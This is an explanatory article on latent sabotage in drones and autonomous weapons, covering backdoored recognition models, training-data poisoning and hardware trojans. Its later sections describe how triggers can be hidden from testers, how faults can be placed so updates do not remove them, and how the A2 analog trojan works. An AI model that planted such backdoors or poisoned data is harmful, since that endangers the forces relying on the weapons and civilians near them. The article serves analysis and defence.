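# Latent sabotage in autonomous combat systems: hidden faults that wait for a critical moment

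## What is latent sabotage in an unmanned combat system?

Latent sabotage is a deliberate, hidden alteration that leaves a system working normally until a chosen condition makes it fail or misbehave. In an unmanned combat system, meaning a vehicle or weapon with no crew aboard, the alteration may be in a chip, ordinary software or a trained AI model. The saboteur may have made it years before the weapon reaches a battlefield. In the meantime, the owner tests, trains with and stores the weapon, and it works as it should.

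American policy has recognized this possibility since at least 2012. A Pentagon directive from November of that year lists infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the ways autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can fail, along with human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attack, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time. The supply chain means all the firms, parts, data, software and updates that go into a system before and during its service.

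### Unmanned, remotely piloted and autonomous

"Unmanned" is the broadest of these words. It means only that nobody is on board. The Pentagon office that took over most American drone programmes in July 2026 covers drones in the air, on land, on the sea and under it, "both autonomous and remotely-controlled", according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*. On 12 July 2026 US forces sent three Corsairs, which are explosive unmanned boats, into a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas. This was the first known American use of sea drones in combat, according to Small Wars Journal's *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (2026). The boats count as unmanned regardless of how much of the steering was done by a person and how much by software.

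A person steers a remotely piloted weapon, usually by watching video from the weapon's camera. One example is the F10, a small four-rotor aircraft that carries an explosive charge for use against vehicles and people. Its "first-person-view" (FPV) camera shows the pilot the view from its nose. SOF News' *Drone Monthly Update* (2026) describes the F10 in connection with 2,000 FPV drones that the Ukrainian firm F-Drones delivered to the Pentagon for trials.

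The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator could override but need not direct. Israel's Harpy is a long-standing example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar's emissions and dives on the radar without anyone approving that particular target.

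The Pentagon also has a middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has picked. One example is a drone whose pilot marks a tank and whose software flies the last few hundred metres. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* points out that the test is who chooses the target, but finds it unclear how the Pentagon reads "specific target groups". If an operator may pick a whole formation and leave the software to find its members, there is little difference between a semi-autonomous weapon and a fully autonomous one.

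Autonomy is easier to understand as a property of individual steps in an attack than of a whole machine. In the late 1950s, the American air-defence network SAGE automatically turned radar returns into tracks and showed its operators which defences were in range, but the operators gave the order to engage. The United States later fielded weapons that automate every step, according to a history by the Washington think tank CNAS (2021). The risk of latent sabotage depends less on whether a weapon is labelled autonomous than on which of these steps rely on chips and code that someone could have altered.

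### The parts of an armed drone

One example of an unmanned combat system is a medium-sized armed drone that finds vehicles by itself and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. Its sensors are a daylight camera, an infrared camera, often a laser rangefinder, and the gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure the drone's own motion. The rest of the machine depends on the information these sensors provide, so if none of them registers a vehicle, no later part can make up for it.

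The processor is the chip, or more often the small set of chips, that does the computing. It determines whether each calculation is correct and on time, which matters in an aircraft that may correct its balance hundreds of times a second. Firmware is the low-level software stored in the devices themselves, including the motor controllers, camera, radio, battery and main computer. It determines what a device physically does when it receives a command. In the main computer, it usually also determines which other software may start.

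The trained recognition model is a neural network that labels objects in pictures. Engineers train it by showing it many labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write out rules for what a tank looks like. In use, the model takes in a video frame and outputs boxes, each with a label such as "truck" or "tank" and a score for the strength of the match. The surrounding software discards any box that scores below a threshold. Together, the model and this software determine what the operator sees as a possible target. In an autonomous weapon, they have much more influence over what is attacked, because no operator looks at the picture afterwards.

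Navigation combines satellite signals, the motion sensors and sometimes a comparison of the ground below with a stored map to determine the drone's position. The drone uses that position to work out its route and aim, and whether it is still inside the area where its orders permit an attack. The data link carries video down and commands up, normally by radio, though some short-range drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable instead. The link determines which orders reach the drone and how much of the drone's view reaches the operator. The ground station, with its screens, controls and planning software, determines what the operator sees when he decides and how his decision becomes a command.

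Update and maintenance tools are easy to forget because they never fly. They are the laptops, test equipment and servers that technicians use to load new software, maps and versions of the recognition model. These tools determine what software all the other parts run, and technicians plug them into one drone after another.

A cheap FPV quadcopter has fewer of these parts, and its pilot picks the target from the video. Latent sabotage is still possible, because the drone relies on a processor, firmware, a radio and an update tool. Having a pilot makes it harder to corrupt the choice of target, but not obviously harder to make the drone fall out of the sky.

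### Trigger, payload and dormancy

Suppose an army buys two thousand identical medium-sized drones. Somebody with access to their software has added a hidden rule that makes a drone stop reporting mobile air-defence launchers once its radio receives a certain short signal. The drone still reports everything else. This example has the three elements of latent sabotage.

The trigger is the condition that activates the hidden alteration. Here it is the signal, but it could also be a date, a place or an object in the camera's view. A saboteur wants a trigger that testers will not set off by chance and that will reliably occur in the war he has in mind. A signal he can send himself meets both requirements.

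The payload is what the alteration does once triggered. (Drone engineers also use the word for the camera or warhead a drone carries, but this sense comes from computer security.) In the example, the payload is an omission. A saboteur could instead have chosen a shutdown or an attack on the wrong target. Either would do more visible damage, whereas an omission can go unnoticed. The video keeps running and the software still draws boxes around trucks, but it leaves a launcher under a tree unlabeled. An alert operator might spot the launcher on the screen, but no operator is watching if the army has handed target selection to the software.

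Dormancy is the period between the alteration and the trigger, when the altered drone behaves like a clean one. The army holds exercises with real launchers parked in the fields, and the drones find them. These results are genuine, but they only show how the drone behaves before it receives the signal, and the army has no reason to suspect that it would behave differently afterwards. Dormancy is also a risk for the saboteur, because a routine update may overwrite his work in the third year, and he may never learn of it.

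Without the trigger, the drones would miss launchers in the first exercise and the army would send them back. The fault must also be deliberate to count as sabotage, since a failure that nobody intended is only a malfunction. For example, a recognition model whose training images showed no launchers in snow could leave the same gap on the operator's screen in winter.

Enemies can also defeat a drone without having had access to it beforehand. Jamming drowns out the data link or the satellite signals with radio noise during the fight. Spoofing uses false navigation signals to make a properly working receiver compute the wrong position. In a live hijacking, an intruder breaks into the control link during the mission and sends his own commands. The invented drone looks a little like a victim of electronic warfare too, because the enemy has to transmit something to it, but the same transmission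 would have no effect on a drone that hadn't been sabotaged.

### The comparison with a sleeper agent

A combat system with latent sabotage broadly resembles a sleeper agent, a spy who lives for years as an ordinary citizen until a message arrives. The system's long clean record serves as cover, and a check of its past behavior finds nothing because the fault has not yet had any effect.

The comparison to a sleeper agent is misleading about what happens inside the drone. A human sleeper conceals an intention, but an altered drone need not have one, and any intention belongs to the people who altered it. The drone is not pretending during exercises. Its software contains a condition that triggers the sabotage, and for years that condition is not met.

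This affects how an owner might discover the problem. Investigators catch spies partly through signs of a double life, such as unexplained money, odd contacts or a change of heart. A few altered lines of code give no such signs, so the investigator must find the lines themselves or the people who put them there. The saboteur also loses a spy's ability to wait if the moment is wrong or improvise if the plan fails. The drone in the example will stop reporting launchers whenever it receives the signal, even if somebody on a peacetime test range happens to transmit something close enough to it. A spy is also only one person, whereas an alteration made once can be copied to all two thousand drones.

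### How far armed forces rely on unmanned weapons

Reliance on drones is already heavy in the war in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives an unattributed estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. Both figures can be right, since one measures strikes and the other casualties.

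The Ukrainian defence ministry's own, more detailed tally counts more than 2 million Russian targets hit by Ukrainian drones between January and 17 November 2026, with the monthly count rising from about 105,800 in January to about 257,000 in October, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026). Russia also fields many drones. Ukrainian units hit 408,000 of them in just under ten months, including more than 35,000 of the long-range Shahed type, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). The ministry adds that units record every hit on video and that Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology cluster, verifies them. This makes hits harder to invent, but Ukraine is still counting its own successes in a war, and a hit does not always destroy the target. The order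 of magnitude is probably right.

The United States started later and is trying to catch up. In 2026 it sent its Central Command, which covers the Middle East, more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 unmanned boats and submarines, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). SOF News reports that a separate $1 billion programme, Drone Dominance, is meant to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

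On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the services (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). There are now eleven combatant commands, and the last addition was Space Command in 2019. The new command does not yet exist, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operation. She also notes that a new unified command must be authorised by statute, though the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

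Funding is also unsettled. The Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, about 240 times the previous year's $226 million, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). But Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that after Thanksgiving congressional leaders had still not agreed on even the total defence budget.

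Nearly all of these figures count unmanned weapons without showing how many can choose their own targets. In Ukraine, pilots using video screens still fly a large share of them. The American office buying drones is relying on commercial production lines and modular software baselines, according to ExecutiveGov, so many drones of different makes may end up running some of the same code.

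## Why might an enemy sabotage unmanned weapons in advance, and how sound is the argument?

An enemy who expects to meet thousands of drones in battle can prepare to shoot them down, or he can try to arrange in peacetime that they fail. The argument that such sabotage is a serious danger has five premises:

1. Code and trained models determine what an unmanned weapon does, and people can change them.
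2. An enemy can get at the code, or at the chips that run it, somewhere between the weapon's design and its retirement.
3. The change can survive tests and years of peacetime use without anyone noticing it.
4. The enemy can make it take effect when it matters.
5. It does more damage than the same change would do in crewed weapons, because nobody is aboard to notice or intervene and because so many units share software.

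It is fairly easy to tell a plausible story for each premise separately, but harder to tell one in which they all hold for the same saboteur and the same alteration, as the argument requires. A factory worker who can reach a drone's motor controllers may be unable to choose when they fail, and an intelligence service that knows exactly when it wants them to fail may have nobody in the factory.

### Who has made the argument

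In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) asked how to stop an enemy from capturing a robot and reprogramming it to attack its former owners. They thought this was more likely with robots than with tanks or aircraft, which usually suffer heavy damage before capture. The obvious safeguard is a "kill switch" that shuts the robot down, but they noted that an enemy might find a way to use it too. In these scenarios the enemy acts on a weapon already in the field.

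Vignard's 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, comes much closer to latent sabotage. She describes an attack already inside an autonomous weapon, "lying in wait and triggered with no advance warning". Her example is a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the makers, so the flaw may be accidental. But she adds that suppliers can also deliberately build backdoors into their code, and with that addition her paper contains nearly the whole argument.

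Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, drew the most pessimistic conclusion from it. His *Subverting Skynet* (2022) names three ways to disable an autonomous weapon or turn it against its makers: tampering with the algorithm during design, poisoning the training data (planting examples that teach the model something its makers did not want), and manipulating the physical objects that the weapon has learned to respond to. Tampering and poisoning are latent sabotage if they take effect only when triggered. Manipulating an object need not be latent sabotage, since an enemy can paint a misleading pattern on a truck without touching the weapon.

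In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at the American think tank RAND write about robots in general. They see danger in combining agile, dexterous robots with artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can handle most kinds of mental work as well as people do. In an April 2025 draft, quoted by the technology site The Sociable, they write that robots might be "one software update or hack away" from a kind of insurgency. A malicious update would alter the robots' software, but the phrase doesn't specify whether the change would lie dormant, and "hack" also covers live intrusion.

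By 2026 dormant sabotage had become a theme in the military press. Vocolife's *AI Sleeper Agents*, a summary of a Military.com article from May, describes the danger as behavior deliberately hidden in an AI model that appears only under particular conditions. This is usually called a backdoor. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) calls it a "neural trojan" and lists it among four kinds of attack on AI systems in defence, infrastructure and business.

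So Vignard, Maschmeyer and the 2026 articles are at least partly about hidden alteration, while the 2008 report is about hacking and capture. RAND's phrase could mean either. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) say that until recently hardly anyone had taken seriously the deliberate exploitation of AI flaws in autonomous weapons. That seems fair for trained models, but less so for the supply chain, which the Pentagon's 2012 directive already listed as a way to attack such weapons.

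### Getting at the code

Software determines what an unmanned weapon does, but there is a limit to what a saboteur can do with it. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), points out that a hacker can only affect processes that computers control. An old field gun would have very few of these, but in a drone nearly everything runs through computers. A mechanical safety catch on the warhead might still be out of the hacker's reach, and designers can add more such barriers.

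The evidence on enemy access to weapons predates the current rush to buy drones, and much of it comes from the Pentagon's own testers. Vignard reports that Michael Gilmore, then head of the Pentagon's operational testing office, concluded from a 2014 review that nearly all the weapons tested had significant vulnerabilities to cyber attack.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in October 2018. It looked at tests from 2012 to 2017 and found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that the Pentagon had tested. Olejnik, a security researcher, notes that some of these allowed full control of a system, and that such findings rarely become public. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's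 password in nine seconds. Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. One test report showed that a programme had fixed only one of the twenty vulnerabilities testers had found earlier.

GAO returned to the subject in March 2021. Pentagon officials could point to more expertise, better testing and new guidance, but three of the five programmes GAO examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements.

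These reviews describe weapons from roughly a decade ago, and they only partly support the access premise. The testers broke into finished systems as an intruder would, which shows that the systems were vulnerable but not that an enemy had ever broken in. Control over one test vehicle also does not give an enemy control over the rest of the fleet. To get that, the enemy has to intervene earlier in production, where the maker copies the same code or chip design into every unit.

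Some potential enemies are already in the supply chain. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, producing autonomous drones in large numbers would require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives do not yet exist. A state whose own firms make the parts has access that no hacker can match. However, the maker of a motor or a battery often doesn't know which machine it will end up in, and has much less scope for sabotage than the maker of a flight computer. Vignard adds that armed forces adopt civilian technology that was designed without military security in mind, and then try to add the protection afterwards. Access is probably the best supported of the premises open to question, provided that the enemy is a patient state with a foothold in industry.

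### Lasting until the war

Lin and colleagues give two reasons why testing cannot certify a military robot as free of errors. The test range is simpler and more orderly than a battlefield, and the robot's software may run to millions of lines, too many to test in every combination. They were writing about accidental errors, but a deliberate fault is harder to find because the saboteur can choose a trigger that he knows the testers will not produce.

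It is less clear that a saboteur's alteration would stay hidden long enough. Vignard cites the Heartbleed bug, a flaw that sat in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone found it. She also cites an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before they are found and patched. A saboteur who wants to wait five years for a war would need the alteration to last six times that average. But a flaw in a weapon might last longer than one in common internet software, because thousands of outsiders examine that software and very few people outside the manufacturer ever see a weapon's code.

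Vignard names two further conditions that would help a saboteur. The first is that a weapon stays out for a long time without contact, so its owner can't check it and may be unable to repair it or call it back. The second is that people who work with learning machines get used to being surprised by them. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that no expert had thought of, and it turned out to be a good one. An operator who has seen his drones' odd behavior turn out to be clever has less reason to be alarmed the next time one behaves oddly.

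The most practical objection to this premise is that updates may erase the alteration. Maschmeyer writes in Lawfare, a website on national security and law, that victims who discover a cyber operation can cancel the intruder's access, patch the flaw and remove the malicious software. An owner can also remove the alteration without ever discovering it. Suppose the owner replaces a drone's software once a year for ordinary reasons, and each replacement has a one-in-five chance of removing the alteration by accident. The chance that it is still there after five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the makers rewrite the software every month, the alteration is much less likely to last that long.

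A saboteur can make a fault more likely to survive by hiding it somewhere that software updates do not change, such as the chips. If he has altered the tool that builds or installs the updates, each new version may bring the fault back. Poisoned training data will do the same as long as engineers reuse it for the next model. The objection that updates would remove the fault is therefore strong against a few lines hidden in ordinary drone software, but much weaker against changes to hardware, tools or data, which are also harder for a saboteur to reach.

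### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's main objection to grand claims about cyber attack concerns timing and effect. In his 2021 article he treats hacking as a form of subversion, which secretly exploits weaknesses in somebody else's system. Subversion takes few resources and is easy to deny, but the attacker depends on a system he did not design and on secrecy that he may lose. Maschmeyer argues that the attacker therefore has to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity covers both how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are. Control is the attacker's command over the system he has broken into and over the consequences.

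The trade-off arises because each improvement has a drawback. An attacker in a hurry studies his target less, so he makes more mistakes and the victim is more likely to catch him. Targeting more machines gives more people a chance to notice. Precise effects take longer to prepare and usually limit him to fewer targets. Maschmeyer says an attacker can maximize at most two of the three. He tests the theory against five disruptive Russian operations in Ukraine and finds that it fits. He also mentions Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, which an antivirus firm in Belarus discovered because it had spread far beyond the plant.

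Latent saboteurs respond to this trade-off by giving up speed, taking years over the work in the hope of getting both intensity and control. Maschmeyer allows that an attacker can have both by working extremely slowly. But the risk of discovery grows with the length of the wait and the number of altered weapons. Suppose that each of two thousand altered drones has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of behaving strangely enough to reveal the sabotage. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one drone does so within a year is about 86%. The saboteur needs the chance for each drone to be far smaller, so the alteration must have almost no noticeable effect until it is triggered.

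Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, replies that the theory underrates attacks that reach many victims through one shared weakness. Russian intruders who broke into the software firm SolarWinds gained access to 18,000 organizations and exploited more than a hundred of them. Older computer worms spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same flaws, so the worms' makers did not have to guess much about the next victim. An attacker would have to guess even less about a fleet of identical drones.

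Maschmeyer (2022) replies to Healey in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that a larger scale also means a greater risk of losing control. This is convincing for the internet, where an attack may come back to hurt the attacker, but less so for an alteration that exists in only one model of drone and cannot spread to other systems. The risk returns if the saboteur has altered a common chip that his own side or its allies also buy.

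According to another reply, published in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could help in a crisis within hours, because it inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency. If that is right, Maschmeyer has mistaken a bureaucratic problem for an inherent limit of cyber operations. But this does little to support the argument for advance sabotage, because a force that could break into enemy drones within hours would have less reason to hide anything in them years before.

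### Making it count on the day

A saboteur would find it hard to time the fault. Unless he decides when to attack, he does not know when the war will start, so a fault set for a fixed date is close to useless. A radio signal would let him choose the moment, but it has to reach the drones, and a drone that flies by itself in radio silence may have no receiver switched on. He could have the fault triggered by something the camera is bound to see in battle, but the camera may see it first in an exercise and trigger the fault too early.

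A saboteur cannot rehearse the effect on the real fleet. As Maschmeyer points out, a bomb's destructive power follows from physics, so planners can calculate it in advance, and the bomb still works if the victim knows it is coming. Neither is true of a hidden alteration. Maschmeyer's example is Nitro Zeus, an American plan to shut down Iran's air defences, communications and power grid by cyber attack. The United States never carried it out, so nobody knows how much of it would have worked.

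An enemy can rehearse sabotage more easily on drones than on a national power grid. He can buy the same commercial model, or repair a crashed one, and test his trigger as often as he likes. But he cannot test it on the whole fleet running last month's software, or find out what several hundred operators will do when their drones start to malfunction. A careful general would therefore treat the sabotage as a bonus and not send an assault force that depended on it.

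However, sabotage may not need to achieve much. Healey uses the example of Nitro Zeus to argue that when cyber forces disable air defences on the morning of a larger attack, they are supporting an ordinary military operation and do not have to win anything on their own. Blinding drones for six hours might be enough. Maschmeyer accepts that cyber attacks can play this supporting role but insists that the same problems of secrecy and control remain.

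Jamming could achieve some of the same effects more cheaply. An army can jam drones it has never had access to, see fairly quickly whether the jamming is working, and change frequency the same afternoon if it isn't. Even a famous supposed cyber attack may have been jamming. When Israel bombed a target in Syria in 2007 without losing an aircraft, many people credited hackers, but Maschmeyer notes that some aviation analysts thought the Israelis had simply overpowered the air defences electronically.

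This objection is very strong for radio-controlled drones. It is hard to see why anyone would spend years gaining secret access when a jammer on a truck might be enough. But drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio link to jam, and neither do drones that find and attack targets on their own. Vignard mentions that some people argue for autonomous weapons because they would keep working when the enemy jams communications. If armies follow that advice, their enemies will have more reason to look for a way into the software beforehand. Jamming can also help hide sabotage, since an operator cut off by jamming will not see that the software has stopped reporting targets.

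### Crewed weapons depend on software too

A modern fighter cannot stay in the air without its computers, and aircraft of the same type run much the same software. A fault hidden in the flight controls could destroy a very expensive aircraft and kill the pilot. A saboteur who can choose only one aircraft should probably choose a crewed one over an unmanned one.

This is a serious problem for the claim that unmanned weapons are especially exposed. Shared software cannot be the whole difference, and Vignard accepts that a flaw may recur in every weapon of the same class, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. But she thinks a flaw in an autonomous weapon may go unnoticed for longer, because its operators are further away, see less of what it does and have fewer chances to step in.

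How much a crew helps depends on what the sabotage does. A pilot who can see a missile launcher through the windscreen will wonder why his display does not show it. He can also refuse to fire at a target that looks wrong. If the sabotage switches off the engine, he can do little more than eject. Remote operators can spot some display and targeting errors over video, but an autonomous weapon has nobody to spot them at the moment of attack, which makes it more vulnerable to that kind of sabotage.

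Lin and colleagues even count the human operator as a weakness. They say that earlier weapons needed one, which gave opponents a "soft underbelly" to attack. An enemy can deceive or shoot a pilot. Removing the crew prevents such attacks but also removes a way of catching sabotage, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

The number and price of unmanned weapons may matter more than their lack of a crew. Armies buy cheap drones by the tens of thousands, often with commercial parts, and cannot examine each one as closely as a fighter jet. They also want the drones to work with one another, which favours common software. Vignard notes that using different code in different weapons would limit the damage from any one flaw, but common code makes the weapons easier to connect. The claim about greater damage is sound for weapons that choose their own targets and for large, uniform fleets, but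 it is too broad when applied to all unmanned weapons.

### Doubt, haste and deterrence

A saboteur can do harm before anything fails, because the owner may stop trusting his weapons. *Subverting Skynet* describes this as a fundamental uncertainty that extends from strategic planners to soldiers in the field. Vignard expects that if a single autonomous weapon turned on its own side, the owner might ground the whole class while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human mistake or an attack. So a saboteur who altered only a few units might still put the rest out of action for weeks.

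An enemy might not even need to alter those few. During a crisis, he could falsely claim to have sabotaged a fleet. Grounding thousands of drones on an enemy's word would be foolish, but the owner would find it hard to ignore the claim completely, particularly if inspectors had once found something suspicious.

Maschmeyer suggests using counterintelligence to catch people who tamper with weapons, and keeping enough human forces to overpower any autonomous weapons that go wrong. Both remedies make the weapons less attractive, and *Subverting Skynet* concludes that, in 2022, the strategic difficulties of deploying them outweighed the opportunities. Countries at war have to weigh the danger of sabotage against the disadvantages of fighting without the weapons. Ukraine, which relies on drones for most of its strikes, has plainly decided that it cannot do without them, though many of those drones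 still have a pilot.

Hidden sabotage may also tempt the side that planted it to start a war sooner. Vignard notes that an exploit for an unknown flaw becomes worthless once somebody discovers it or the attacker uses it. Much the same is true of a planted fault. In a crisis, the victim is likely to inspect its equipment and load new software, either of which could remove the fault. A government that already expects war then has a reason to attack before it loses its secret advantage. Strategists have long had a similar worry about missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground, because each side may fear losing them by waiting.

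This pressure has limits, because a planted fault gives no reason to fight to a government that wants to avoid war. Maschmeyer also thinks that covert cyber operations are unreliable and best suited to long, low-stakes competition. If he is right, leaders should find them less attractive as the stakes and the urgency rise. A government that doubts its sabotage will not rush to war to avoid losing it, so the danger comes from a government that trusts its sabotage too much, perhaps because its intelligence service has never had to show that it works.

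Latent sabotage is awkward to use as a threat. To deter an enemy, a government has to let it know what it risks, but an enemy that learns its drones contain a hidden fault will start looking for it. Healey imagines a partial disclosure, which he calls brandishing. In his example, if nobody had discovered the SolarWinds intrusion, Russia could have made all the infected computers restart at the same moment, just after a speech by Putin warning the United States to back down. Maschmeyer answers that the benefit is unclear, and that Russia would probably have lost access that was more valuable for spying. Grounding an enemy's drones for an hour as a demonstration would have the same drawback.

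Secret sabotage may make the saboteur harder to deter. Suppose that a small country relies on its drones to discourage an invasion, and its larger neighbour believes that it can disable half of them. The small country refuses to give way in a dispute because it thinks its force is strong, and the neighbour attacks because it expects weak resistance. Neither can correct the other's estimate beforehand, because the neighbour cannot reveal the sabotage and the small country doesn't know to ask about it. If an update has since removed the fault, the neighbour will find out only after it has invaded.

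## How can chips and ordinary software be altered to fail later?

Where a saboteur hides a fault affects its chance of surviving updates. It also determines whom he has to bribe or hack and how well he can choose the moment of failure. His earliest opportunity comes when engineers design the chip, often years before anyone has thought of the weapon. Later opportunities come during manufacturing, software development, delivery, updates and repair.

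### Chip design

Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuitry a hardware trojan. Villasenor (2013) argues in *Compromised By Design*, a Brookings Institution paper, that trojans are easiest to insert at the design stage. The company in charge of a large chip designs only part of it and buys other parts, called blocks, from other firms as files that resemble computer code. These firms may subcontract some of their work, so dozens or hundreds of engineers can have access to the design, as can anyone who hacks the computers that store it. Keeping the work in the company's own country gives little protection against a hacker or a disloyal employee.

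Villasenor counts more than 5,000 new chip designs a year and hundreds of thousands of designers. If one designer in a thousand were willing to corrupt a chip, for money or some other reason, there would be hundreds of willing people with the right skills. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption, though, and most of these people would be working on chips that never end up in weapons. Villasenor's answer is that an attacker can alter a commercial chip that sells in the millions and ignore nearly all the copies. This suits a spy, who can wait for a chip to reach a useful target, better than a saboteur who needs one particular fleet to fail.

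Armed forces buy from this common stock. In the late 2000s, the US military bought only about 1% of the world's integrated circuits, according to a Newswise summary of an article on the Pentagon's search for hidden "kill switches". A customer that small has little influence over how the whole industry works.

### Kill switches and entry points

A kill switch makes a chip stop working. For example, the blocks of a chip take turns using a shared internal connection, and one corrupted block that never releases it can halt the rest. Villasenor compares the effect to turning all the traffic lights in a city red. Software checks might not show which chip was responsible. A drone would probably crash, leaving wreckage for investigators to examine.

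A covert entry point lets someone into the chip later to copy data or change what the chip does. Until then, the chip works normally. The saboteur doesn't have to decide years ahead what should go wrong, but he has to be able to reach the chip again, which is hard when the drone is in a crate or flying without a radio link.

Popular Science's *Hacked Hardware Could Cause The Next Big Security Breach* (2015) imagines a third possibility, in which a worker at a chip factory alters a chip so that a drone fires at a school when it reaches certain coordinates. The magazine calls this a worst case, and it is hard to see how one factory worker could manage it. He would need far more knowledge than he would to make the chip stop working, because his circuit would have to recognize positions and firing commands in the signals of software that someone else had not yet written.

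### Triggers that testers miss

The simplest trigger is time, but many chips can't track the date, only how long they have been running. An attack drone that spends four years in storage and two hours in the air would never reach a trigger set at a hundred hours of running time. A chip that receives satellite signals can get the date and its position from them. Villasenor mentions both as possible triggers, along with use in a particular defence facility. Tests could miss a position trigger because drones are seldom tested over enemy territory, but jamming of satellite navigation there could stop the trigger from working.

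A saboteur can also use a rare piece of data as the trigger. If it is one particular 64-bit value, testers trying a billion values per second would need about 585 years to try all of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. The saboteur knows the value and needs only one attempt, provided they can get it to the chip through a radio, a sensor or a file.

Other triggers need a sequence of events, none of which does anything alone. If four independent events each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in a test session, all four will occur in only one session in a trillion. The circuit can also require them to occur in a certain order. This rarity also makes the sequence harder for the saboteur to produce on a battlefield.

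Testers can't rely on understanding the whole chip. Villasenor notes that a large chip in the early 1970s had a few thousand transistors, the tiny switches that make up its logic, and that its designers could recognise an unauthorised change. By 2013, chips routinely had more than a billion transistors, and no single person understood every detail. Testers therefore try a small sample of the possible inputs and infer how the chip will handle the rest, which catches accidental flaws much better than deliberate ones.

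### An alteration made in the factory

Designers send the finished design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The design describes shapes in silicon and metal but doesn't label what each circuit does. Foundry staff would have to work that out before they could usefully alter the chip, so Villasenor considers chips harder to sabotage during manufacture than during design.

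Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, showed that the harder route, sabotage at the foundry, is possible. They assumed a saboteur who cannot enlarge the chip or move any part of it, so he has to use the gaps between existing circuits. He also doesn't know what tests the customer will run. The University of Michigan team put such an alteration into the OR1200, a freely available processor design, and had chips made because no ordinary simulation tool could handle the whole attack.

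Earlier trojans usually counted events with digital circuits, which take up a lot of space. A2 counts with electric charge. A tiny capacitor gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches, and the charge leaks away while the wire is idle. Ordinary programs seldom switch that wire, so the capacitor stays nearly empty. A specially written program switches it often enough to fill the capacitor, and the circuit then changes a single stored bit. That bit determines whether a program has ordinary rights or those of the operating system, so changing it gives the attacker control of the processor. A2 needs as little as one added gate (a basic logic circuit), while an all-digital version with the same function took 91 standard circuit cells.

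The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at the same temperatures, never triggered it. The alteration took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. Inspectors sometimes look for trojans by checking for unusual power use or delay, but this one barely affected either. In simulation, the trigger drew at most half a microwatt, compared with thousands of microwatts for the processor, and slowed the nearby wire by about 1/3,000 of a clock cycle. Matthew Hicks, a member of the team, says in Communications of the ACM that defence tools look for ones and zeros, but an attack need not follow digital rules.

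Another known factory attack changes the electrical properties of existing transistors. Because it adds no circuits, it is very hard to see under a microscope. But Yang and colleagues point out that this method limits how elaborate its trigger can be, so ordinary tests are more likely to set it off. A2 was an attempt to make a complicated trigger without the bulk that usually reveals one.

The experiment ran only five programs in a laboratory, however, which is a weak substitute for years of service. The researchers had also laid out the processor themselves, and they concede that a foundry worker would have more trouble finding the right wire. A2 responds only to a program running on the chip, so a saboteur who couldn't get his own code into the drone would have to find another input that had the same effect. The experiment is good evidence that a physical alteration can pass ordinary tests,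 but much weaker evidence that someone in a foundry could disable a particular weapon at a chosen time.

### The 2012 dispute over a military chip

Villasenor warns that a designer caught with a hidden entry point could claim he had added it to test prototypes and forgotten to remove it. A dispute the year before had shown how hard it is to judge such an explanation.

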